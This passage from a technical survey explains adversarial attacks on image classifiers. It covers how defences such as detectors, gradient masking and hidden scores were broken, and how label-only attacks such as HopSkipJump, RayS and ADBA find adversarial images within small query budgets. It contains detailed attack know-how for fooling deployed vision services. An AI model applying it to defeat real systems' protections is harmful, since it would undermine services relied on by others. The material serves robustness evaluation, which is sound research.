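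| Disagreement under random dropout (MNIST) | 75% detected | 98% succeed, 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Blurring the image (MNIST) | 80% of attacks undone | distance unchanged |

Six of the ten defences were much less effective than believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Against attacks that targeted them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

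To attack the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one function. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$ out of $N$, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's output, which is positive when it rejects the image. Then define

$$G_i(x) = \begin{cases} Z_i(x) & i \le N \\ (D(x) + 1)\,\max_j Z_j(x) & i = N + 1 \end{cases}$$

If the largest logit is 10 and the detector returns 0.2, the extra class scores 12, so $G$ labels the image "adversarial". If the detector returns $-0.2$, the extra class scores 8, so $G$ returns the classifier's own label. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ return the target class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

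The same construction mostly failed against the dropout detector, which switches off random parts of the network, classifies the image 30 times and rejects it if the answers vary too much. The detector caught 60% of the attacks. Its uncertainty score comes from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so gradient descent could not balance it against the other terms in the loss. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the score from the loss. They fixed a set of networks, each with different parts switched off, and looked for an image that all of them would give the target label, since this agreement also keeps the uncertainty low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had tested only the first loss, the detector would have looked moderately effective.

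Dropout was the only method Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it raised the distance between original and adversarial images about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible to people. Some of the other successes came from peculiarities of the dataset. The border pixels of MNIST digits are nearly always zero, and the principal-component detector had picked up the slight changes that attacks made to them. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and there the difference disappeared.

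Attacks also worked without access to the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the MNIST training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a copy of the extra-class defence and generated adversarial images against it. These images fooled the defender's version 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of transfer attack on an undefended network.

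### Gradient masking on a staircase

A detector adds a condition that the attack has to meet. Other defences left the attacker's goal as it was but made the gradient useless, and a one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the classifier's margin loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = 2.5 - \lfloor x \rfloor$$

where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down. The loss is 2.5 from 0 up to 1, then drops to 1.5, 0.5 and finally $-0.5$ at $x = 3$, where the classifier starts giving the wrong label. The original input is $x_0 = 0.5$ and the perturbation budget is 3, so every point from 3 to 3.5 is an adversarial example within the attacker's reach.

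A gradient attack computes the slope at 0.5, which is zero. Its update, $x \leftarrow x - \eta \cdot 0$, therefore leaves the input unchanged no matter how many steps it runs, and the test records the input as robust.

Now suppose the attacker queries the points one unit to either side. The losses are $\mathcal{L}(1.5) = 1.5$ and $\mathcal{L}(-0.5) = 3.5$, so the estimated slope is $(1.5 - 3.5)/2 = -1$. The attacker moves one unit to the right, to 1.5, and queries 2.5 and 0.5, which again gives a slope of $-1$. The attacker then moves to 2.5. The fifth query is at 3.5, where the loss is $-0.5$ and the attack has succeeded.

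The attack works because it compares points far enough apart. With a spacing of 0.01 it would have found $\mathcal{L}(0.51) - \mathcal{L}(0.49) = 0$ and stayed put, just like the gradient attack. The reason becomes clear from the average of the loss over a window of width $2h$ and the slope of that average:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_h(x) = \frac{1}{2h}\int_{x-h}^{x+h} \mathcal{L}(t)\,dt, \qquad \bar{\mathcal{L}}_h'(x) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x+h) - \mathcal{L}(x-h)}{2h}$$

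The two-sided difference is the exact slope of the averaged loss. With $h = 1$, averaging turns this staircase into a straight ramp with slope $-1$. With a very small $h$, most averaging windows fit inside one step, so the average is flat there. Rounding the returned probabilities, as Bhagoji and colleagues did, produces a similar staircase.

A defence called k-winners-take-all builds something close to this staircase into a network. Each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which ones survive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted the margin and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, or about two million gradient calculations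 per image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ fell from the reported 13.1% to zero. For a version that also used adversarial training, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. This attack needs access to the full model. It would fail on the invented staircase, where every gradient in the average is zero, but the real plateaus slope slightly, so averaging over many of them recovers the wider trend.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that necessarily results from a defence's design, and describes three causes. Gradients are shattered when the defence includes a non-differentiable step, as in the staircase, or when numerical errors corrupt the calculation. They are stochastic when the defence makes random choices, so each gradient reflects only one set of choices. They vanish or explode when the defence repeats a calculation many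 times before classifying. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, uses the same classification.

### Obscurity to an attack

Uesato and colleagues looked for masking with SPSA, the attack from the previous section that estimates gradients from random patterns of $+1$ and $-1$. They wanted to find adversarial examples reliably, even if that took many queries. Each step averaged over 8,192 random directions with a trial change of 0.01, and the attack ran for up to 100 steps. At two queries per direction, as in their published algorithm, that allows about 1.6 million queries per image, though many attacks finished within ten steps. They tested 1,000 images per defence, except for PixelDefend, where they used only 100 because it was so slow to run.

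They also re-ran the original type of evaluation under common conditions, so the third column below differs slightly from the published claims.

| Defence | Test | Accuracy, original type of evaluation | Stronger attack | Accuracy under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, $2/255$ | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, $2/255$ | 36% | gradient averaged over random choices | about 1% |
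| Denoising network | ImageNet, $2/255$ | 75% | gradient through the whole system | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

Only PixelDefend and JPEG compression were broken by a query-based attack. The denoising network did not mask gradients. Its original evaluation had transferred adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier, and a plain gradient attack on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero. The denoiser had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks, none of which had access to it. The PixelDefend figure comes from only 100 images and could be off by several percentage points, but that error is small compared with the drop from 75%.

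In terms of robust accuracy, a model's obscurity to attack $a$ is the gap $R_{a,Q}(\varepsilon) - R^*(\varepsilon)$. The true value $R^*$ is unknown, but any stronger attack $b$ gives a lower bound on the gap:

$$R_{a,Q}(\varepsilon) - R^*(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; R_{a,Q}(\varepsilon) - R_{b,Q'}(\varepsilon)$$

For PixelDefend the bound is about 65 percentage points. Obscurity is always relative to a particular attack, and SPSA found adversarial examples for PixelDefend that a transfer attack had missed. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some computationally feasible attack gives a close estimate of its true robustness.

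The idea is useful even before any attack has succeeded, because a tester can ask whether the planned test would find adversarial examples if they existed. Gradient and transfer attacks were inadequate tests of JPEG compression, since a gradient attack can't differentiate the compression step and a transfer attack is optimised against a different classifier. The same reasoning applies to detectors. A generative model that scores how typical an image looks caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples with 1% false alarms, but caught none when Uesato and colleagues added that score to the attack's loss.

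### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

*Obfuscated Gradients* examines nine defences presented at one 2018 conference as robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two, adversarial training and a close relative of it, withstood the attacks as well as their papers had claimed.

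These attacks recovered a usable gradient instead of relying on queries. Where a defence includes a step that can't be differentiated, the attacker runs the real step on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. A step that cleans an image changes it very little, so the approximation can often simply return its input. Where a defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many draws. One paper had dismissed an attack over its large set of random resizings as computationally impossible. Averaging over draws reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

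PixelDefend appears in both 2018 studies. The attack using the repaired gradient reduced its accuracy to 9% at about $8/255$, and SPSA reduced it to about 10%. Two attacks that work so differently are unlikely to share a bug, so their similar results are good evidence that the defence adds little robustness.

Defence papers increasingly followed the advice to design attacks for each defence. Tramèr and colleagues put the share that did so at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and lowered the robust accuracy of every one, mostly with existing tools. Several fell to nearly zero, while one fell from 55% to 37%. They reported every defence they had selected, but they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences across the field could be weakened.

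Several defences made adversarial training less effective. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, reached 32% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training, while the same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist only the attacks used in training, so if the defence weakens those attacks, the network does not learn to resist stronger ones.

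Black-box attacks played a secondary role in these evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues say their final attacks stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss. They recommend score-based and label-only attacks where a loss is hard to differentiate, and argue that even a label-only attack can match a gradient attack if it runs until it converges. They are much more sceptical of transfer attacks, because even the best usually succeed less than half the time and so typically cannot refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

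### When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack

An attacker with the full model can do everything a black-box attacker can, including sending queries, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a tester finds more adversarial examples without the gradient than with it, the gradient attack is faulty.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences from 2018, had this warning sign in its own paper. It replaces each pixel value with a row of bits showing which thresholds the value passes, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the paper's white-box attack. Adversarial examples transferred from another network, which should have been a weaker test, reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attack with a repaired gradient later reduced it to 30%. The transfer attack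 had revealed the fault but not its full extent, so a tester who notices this sign needs to fix the white-box attack rather than just report the lower of the two numbers.

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists other results that point to a broken test:

- A single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- A much larger perturbation budget barely raises the success rate, or an unlimited one leaves some images correctly classified.

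The last of these broke a defence that combined many networks through an error-correcting code. The defence's paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1. With that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so true accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to unstable logarithms in the implementation. After they removed these and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

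Adversarial training gave the opposite result in the test by Uesato and colleagues. Accuracy was 47% under the gradient attack and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under the gradient attack. The two attacks also reached similar margins on nearly every image. Uesato and colleagues call this far from conclusive, since both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples, but it is what one would expect if the gradients were sound. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) used SPSA for the same check on a new type of network.

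The check is much less informative for randomised defences. The ME-Net paper reported that its defence withstood SPSA and a label-only attack, but both attacks work poorly when the classifier's output for the same image changes between queries. Averaging the gradient over 40 random draws cut the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from 35% to 15%.

### Four faults, and what more queries can fix

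The faulty tests had stopped too early, failed to converge, minimised the wrong loss or left out part of the defence. A larger query budget reliably helps only when a test stopped too early.

An attack with too few steps stops while it is still making progress. The original evaluation of one defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with each other, used ten gradient steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Some models need even more steps. Zoran and colleagues found that most of theirs levelled off only near 1,000. A query-based attack can also use too few queries per step. When Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on an undefended ImageNet network for up to 300 steps, 256 directions per step left 29% accuracy and 8,192 left none. At two queries per direction, even the smaller setting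 allowed about 150,000 queries per image, yet it made a network with no defence look partly robust.

An attack can also stall before it reaches the best point, however long it runs. The attack on the group of networks made no further progress after 250 steps, and a success-versus-queries curve would have gone flat with 10% of images apparently safe. Repeating the attack from three random starting points lowered accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to zero. Extra queries therefore help if the tester uses them for new starting points, wider sampling or another method, rather than for more steps of a stalled search.

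Badly scaled steps can have the same effect. One defence's own 2019 evaluation deliberately used a gradient attack without the sign operation that normally fixes the size of each step. When the classifier was confident, the gradient could be $10^{-5}$ or smaller, so the attack barely changed the input. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard classification loss and more than 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues found this gap suspicious and read the code.

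If an attack's loss can fall without bringing the attack closer to success, even a perfect search may end at an image the classifier still labels correctly. One 2020 defence used a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector scored highest. The original evaluation's attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but this could raise all the scores together and leave the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over the other classes. This change of loss, rather than the number of queries, produced the fall from 55% to 37%. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, likewise found that an attack on several target classes was significantly stronger than a computationally intensive gradient attack with random restarts.

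An attack that ignores part of a defence optimises against something other than the full defence, and running it longer does not correct this. A defence called mixup inference blends each input with random other images and averages the results. The original evaluation generated several adversarial examples with an attack that ignored the blending, then averaged them, and reported about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and measured 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% reported for the network without the defence.

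Query-based attacks avoid some of this because each query passes through the whole system. SPSA needed no special treatment of JPEG compression, since every score it received already reflected the compression. An attacker still has to average repeated queries against a randomised defence and include rejection in the loss against a detector. The later AutoAttack suite, which combines a query-based attack with several gradient attacks, made some of these checks routine. However, Tramèr and colleagues had already warned that no fixed attack can replace one designed for the defence.

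## 2018 to 2026: attacks that see only the predicted label

The attacks described so far use gradients or scores, which are unavailable from a service that returns only a label. Almost every small change to the original image leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't estimate a gradient there. The labels become informative only near the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another.

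Decision-based attacks start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and move it towards the original. In a targeted attack, the starting image is usually a photograph of the target class. The starting image may look nothing like the original, since only the final image has to fall within the perturbation budget.

### Finding the boundary

The label changes from wrong to right somewhere on the straight line between the starting image and the original, and binary search finds that point. Suppose the starting image is at a distance of 10 from the original and the label changes at 3.7. The attacker queries the image halfway along, at 5, and gets a wrong label, so the boundary lies between 0 and 5. A query at 2.5 returns the right label, which narrows the range to between 2.5 and 5, and a wrong label at 3.75 narrows it to between 2.5 and 3.75. Each query halves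 the range, so after $k$ queries its width is $10/2^k$. High precision therefore takes few queries. Ten reduce the width to just under 0.01, and twenty reduce it to about 0.00001.

If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest to the original. The line's arbitrary direction is a bigger problem. A point 3.7 away is outside a perturbation budget of 1, so the attacker has to find a better direction.

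### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this with a random walk. Each step of their Boundary Attack moves the image in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and then moves it slightly closer to the original. If the classifier still gives a wrong label, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it goes back to the old one and draws another direction.

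The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of such moves should leave the label wrong. When the share falls well below half, the boundary curves too much for moves of that length, so the attack shortens them. It adjusts the length of the inward move by its success rate in the same way. Near the closest point the attack can reach, only tiny inward moves succeed, and the attack has converged when their length shrinks to zero.

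With enough queries, the Boundary Attack's random walk found perturbations about as small as those of attacks with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, its median squared change per input value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack and $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool, another gradient attack. The Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. These counts are for attacks run to convergence, and Brendel and colleagues note that the walk needs far fewer queries to produce changes too small for people to notice.

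They also tested the Boundary Attack against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This second network gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that its gradients vanish, which at first cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, and on MNIST its perturbations were only about 8% larger in the $\ell_2$ norm for the distilled network than for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 they were about 50% larger, so distillation may have added a little robustness there, but far less than the failed gradient attacks had suggested.

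Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, without using the scores the service returned. Some images needed as little change as those in the ImageNet tests, but most needed a squared change at least ten thousand times larger, which left slightly visible noise in some of them.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards the classifier's answer when it rejects a move, even though a return to the correct label shows which side of the boundary that direction leads to. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both correct and incorrect labels to estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It repeats three steps.

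The first is a binary search from the current image towards the original, which stops just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.

The second step estimates the normal. Let $\phi(x)$ be $+1$ if the classifier gives $x$ a wrong label and $-1$ if it gives the right one. The attack draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1, moves the image a very short distance $\delta$ along each, and queries the results. The estimate is

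$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left(\phi(x + \delta u_b) - \bar{\phi}\right) u_b$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of the $B$ answers. Directions that lead into the wrong-label region count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points across the boundary. The attack subtracts the average because binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If 90 of 100 trial images get a wrong label, most of the unadjusted sum is just the sum of the random directions, which is noise.

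In the third step, the attack moves along the estimated normal, away from the original's region. At iteration $t$, it first tries a move whose length is the current distance to the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$, and halves that length until the classifier gives a wrong label. The next binary search starts from the new position.

Moving further into the wrong-label region helps because the search back towards the original then follows a different line. Suppose the original is at $(0, 0)$ in two dimensions and the classifier gives a wrong label wherever the first coordinate is at least 3. The closest adversarial example is at $(3, 0)$. If the first search ends at $(3, 4)$, the distance from the original is 5. The normal points along the first axis, so a move of length 5 along it leads to $(8, 4)$. The search from there towards the original meets the boundary at $(3, 1.5)$, a distance of 3.35.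 The next move has length $3.35/\sqrt{2} = 2.37$ and leads to $(5.37, 1.5)$, and the search after that ends at $(3, 0.84)$, a distance of 3.11.

#### What the three steps cost

Chen and colleagues use $100\sqrt{t}$ random directions at step $t$, so that the estimate becomes more accurate as the image gets closer. Each direction takes one query. Over twenty steps the total is

$$100 \sum_{t=1}^{20} \sqrt{t} \approx 100 \times 61.7 \approx 6{,}200$$

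queries before any binary searches. A budget of 1,000 queries is only enough for about five steps. The searches add little. HopSkipJump narrows the range to $d^{-3/2}$ of its starting width under the $\ell_2$ norm, where $d$ is the number of input values, which takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Twenty searches therefore add between 360 and 520 queries.

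At the boundary, a yes-or-no answer is surprisingly informative. If the boundary is flat and the image lies exactly on it, each answer gives the sign of $u_b \cdot n$, where $n$ is the true normal. The average of $\phi u_b$ along $n$ is then about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, and the average squared length of the estimate is about $1/B + 2/(\pi d)$. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

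$$\cos(\hat{n}, n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{B}{B + \pi d/2}}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 label-only queries, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.14. An attacker who reads scores could use the same number of queries to measure 50 paired differences, for a cosine of about 0.13, or 99 one-sided differences, for about 0.18. Under these ideal conditions, labels give nearly as good a direction as scores. Many of the extra queries in a label-only attack are used to reach the decision boundary and return to it after every move.

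#### How it compared with earlier attacks

The next table gives median $\ell_2$ distances for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, measured on 100 ImageNet images. Opt is an earlier attack that searches over directions.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

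HopSkipJump found adversarial examples closer to the original images with 5,000 queries than Opt or the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Opt was well ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but well behind it at 20,000. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within $8/255$ of the original under the $\ell_\infty$ norm for about 70% of images in 1,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to match that. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that HopSkipJump also outperformed both attacks at equal query counts on MNIST networks with defences.

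Targeted attacks still needed many queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that starting from an arbitrary photograph of the target class may trap the attack far from the best solution. Even the untargeted version was still improving on ImageNet when they stopped it at 25,000 queries.

### Searching over directions

Another group of attacks searches for the direction from the original image $x_0$ in which the closest adversarial example lies, without estimating the normal. For any direction $v$, let $g(v)$ be the distance from $x_0$ at which the classifier first gives a wrong label. The attacker can measure $g(v)$ by binary search and looks for the direction that minimizes it. Although the classifier returns only labels, $g(v)$ is a distance that changes gradually as $v$ changes.

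Opt minimises $g$ with the finite-difference methods used in score-based attacks, but each value of $g$ requires a binary search. Its successor, Sign-OPT, uses a single query to test whether a small change in direction raises or lowers $g$. It queries the point at distance $g(v)$ along the new direction, and if the label there is already wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random directions in this way and combines the results into an update.

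RayS simplifies the search further for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Since this norm lets every input value change by the full amount, RayS considers only directions made of $+1$ and $-1$. It starts with the direction whose entries are all $+1$ and measures the distance to the boundary. It then reverses the signs in each half of the direction in turn, keeping a reversal only if it shortens the distance. It repeats this with quarters, then eighths, and so on, until the distance falls within the perturbation budget or the queries run out.

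Suppose an image has four pixels, the signs are $d_1$ to $d_4$, and the margin loss at distance $r$ is $0.4 - r(4d_1 + d_2 + d_3 - 2d_4)$. The label changes when the loss reaches zero.

| Signs tried | Distance to boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.100 | starting point |
| − − + + | never reached | discard |
| + + − − | 0.067 | keep |
| − + − − | never reached | discard |
| + − − − | 0.100 | discard |
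| + + + − | 0.050 | keep |
| + + + + | 0.100 | discard |

With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack succeeds at the sixth direction. Reversing the third and fourth pixels together had helped less than reversing the fourth alone, because only the fourth needed to change. Large blocks speed up the early search on real images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, but reversing a block is less effective when its pixels have opposite gradients.

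Attackers need to work with blocks because guessing whole sign patterns at random takes too many queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, estimate how many random patterns an attacker would need for a 50% chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. Their bound gives about 15 trillion. A normal approximation gives around 47 million, which is still far beyond any realistic query budget.

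Other attacks, including SurFree and CGBA, use the geometry of the boundary. CGBA draws a semicircle between the original and a boundary point and runs a binary search along it. If the boundary is flat, the closest adversarial example lies on such a semicircle, so in the two-dimensional example above, a single search from $(3, 4)$ could reach $(3, 0)$. CGBA has a second version for strongly curved boundaries, where this no longer holds.

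### ADBA: comparing directions without measuring them

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that RayS only has to find which of two directions reaches the boundary sooner, not the exact distance to it. ADBA reverses two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, and queries both at the best distance found so far. If neither gets a wrong label, neither is an improvement, and the attack moves on after two queries. If exactly one does, the attack chooses it. If both do, the attack tries a shorter distance.

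For example, suppose the best distance so far is 0.10 and the candidates reach the boundary at 0.04 and 0.07. Both get a wrong label at 0.10, but only the first does at 0.05, so the attack selects the first after four queries, without measuring either distance exactly. Wang and colleagues estimate that locating one boundary to within 0.001, as RayS does, takes about ten queries.

A refined version, ADBA-md, uses the median of the likely boundary distances as the trial distance. If each candidate independently has a probability $a$ of getting a wrong label at that distance, the chance that exactly one does is $2a(1-a)$. This is highest, at one half, when $a = 1/2$, which is the case at the median. The attack then needs two attempts on average, or four queries. In practice it used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, but this doesn't confirm the calculation, because the two candidates differ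 in only a couple of blocks and their distances are therefore not independent. The measured average also presumably includes comparisons that ended after two queries because neither candidate was an improvement.

Wang and colleagues compared six attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. The results below are for ResNet-50, and the query counts include only successful attacks.

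| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 97.9% | 769 | 339 |
| ADBA-md | 99.3% | 686 | 273 |

The gain over RayS is credible, because both attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so their averages cover almost the same set. The HopSkipJump result is much harder to accept. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump reached a median $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.017 on ResNet-50 in 5,000 queries, so it brought more than half of the images well within 0.05. Wang and colleagues give no reason for the difference. They used newer network weights, which may be harder to fool, but RayS still found adversarial examples for almost all the images. HopSkipJump may also have been poorly configured. Liu and colleagues later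 recorded a similar pattern, with HopSkipJump's success rate rising only from 14% at 80 queries to 21% at 5,000. A curve that flat usually means that the attack has stalled.

### Three attacks with very different budgets

Liu and colleagues focused on the first few dozen queries. Their attack, DPAttack, builds a starting direction from the image before sending any queries. It divides the image into small blocks, measures how much each spatial frequency varies from block to block, generates random noise with the same variation, and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50 the boundary was on average 0.078 away along this direction, compared with 0.354 along ADBA's starting direction of all $+1$. DPAttack then flips the signs of whole runs of equal signs, to avoid breaking up the patterns that made the starting direction good. This reduces the roughly 150,000 input values of an ImageNet image to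 6,000 to 20,000 units, depending on the block size.

They gave all attacks the same caps and tested them on 200 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The success rates on ResNet-50 were:

| Query cap | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

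DPAttack's lead over ADBA in success rate fell from 32.5 percentage points at a cap of 50 queries to zero at 5,000. This version of DPAttack never succeeded at caps of 5 and 10 queries, because it uses about 15 queries to choose a block size. At the highest cap, all three attacks succeeded on every image, so their average query counts cover the same images and can be compared directly. RayS averaged 522 queries, ADBA 249 and DPAttack 180.

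These query counts don't carry over to other tests. Wang and colleagues had measured an average of 769 queries for ADBA on ResNet-50 with the same norm and perturbation budget, three times as many. Papers that test the same network can use different weights, images and implementations, so only running the attacks in the same experiment shows which is more efficient.

The improvement was also much smaller on adversarially trained networks. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% of CIFAR-10 images and ADBA on 20.0%, a difference of two images out of 200. On ImageNet, the figures were 48.5% and 45.0%. An attack that saves many queries on ordinary networks may therefore add little to a test of a network trained to resist attacks.

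*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, presented an evolutionary attack called DACES at a workshop of the 2026 WACV computer-vision conference. They ran it for up to 30,000 queries. DACES keeps a normal distribution over possible perturbations and usually draws 23 candidates from it in each generation. It ranks them by their distance from the original, with a large penalty for those the classifier still labels correctly, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones.

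To save queries, DACES at first queries only the candidate closest to the original, out of a population of 23. Once the classifier labels that candidate correctly, the population must be near the boundary, and the attack starts querying the six or so candidates that most influence the next generation. It queries the whole population only when most of those six have crossed the boundary. This lets it complete 80% more generations on the same budget.

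Duwe and colleagues compared five attacks on 200 images per network under the $\ell_2$ norm, using a score that adds up the size of the perturbation over the whole run. DACES had the best average score over seven ImageNet networks, 21% lower than HopSkipJump's. Most of this lead came from the three adversarially trained networks. On the other four, DACES scored only about 5% lower than HopSkipJump on average, and CGBA did better than both on two of them. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, HopSkipJump and CGBA both had better averages than DACES. Duwe and colleagues tuned DACES automatically but left the other attacks at their original settings, so tuning may explain some of its advantage.

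Their results support using several attacks together. When they took the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet image, the average $\ell_2$ distance was 1.44 with DACES and 2.26 without it. DACES therefore found much closer adversarial examples for some images, even though it wasn't the best attack on every network.

Attacks with the same query cap can still start with different information. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin gave their label-only attack a surrogate model to suggest directions. With 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 38.4% of images with one surrogate and 28.1% with another, compared with 1.2% for HopSkipJump. All the attacks had the same cap and perturbation limit, but HopSkipJump had no surrogate. The result shows how much prior knowledge helps at a small budget,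 but not that the search itself is better.

### What hiding the scores achieves

How many more queries a label-only attack needs depends on which attacks are compared. Ilyas and colleagues measured a more than 200-fold increase in 2018 with a label-only method that had to estimate a substitute score from many queries before it could estimate a gradient. Later methods eliminated many of those queries. On Inception-v3, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.7% of images with an average of 418 queries, while the score-based Bandits attack of 2018 succeeded on 95.4% with an average of 1,117. Both tests were untargeted, used the $\ell_\infty$ norm and had a cap of 10,000 queries, but the images and their sizes differed. This rough comparison suggests that six years of improvements in search methods made up for the loss of the scores.

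Without scores, an attacker can't measure progress until the label changes, so the attack takes more queries. The extra queries may cost money or give a stateful detector more chances to catch the attack.

Hiding the scores can't make the classifier itself more robust. Its true robust accuracy $R^*(\varepsilon)$ depends only on the label it gives each nearby image, and hiding the scores changes none of those labels, so every adversarial example remains.

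In the ResNet-50 tests above, more than half of the images would have appeared robust at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 if HopSkipJump had been stopped at 5,000 queries. By 20,000 queries, the attack had found adversarial examples within that budget for more than half of the images.

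## 2019 to 2026: random search and surrogate models reduce the queries needed

An attacker who receives scores doesn't need to estimate a gradient. NES used 50 queries to choose a direction, and none of those images was a serious attempt to fool the classifier. Random search returns to the basic loop of trying a changed image and keeping it if the margin loss falls, so any query may lower the loss or fool the classifier.

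### SimBA: one small change at a time

SimBA (Guo et al., 2019) is a very simple random search. It uses a fixed set of directions at right angles to each other, such as individual pixel values. At each step it picks a direction it has not yet used, moves the image a short way along it, and keeps the move if the loss falls. If not, it tries the same distance in the opposite direction.

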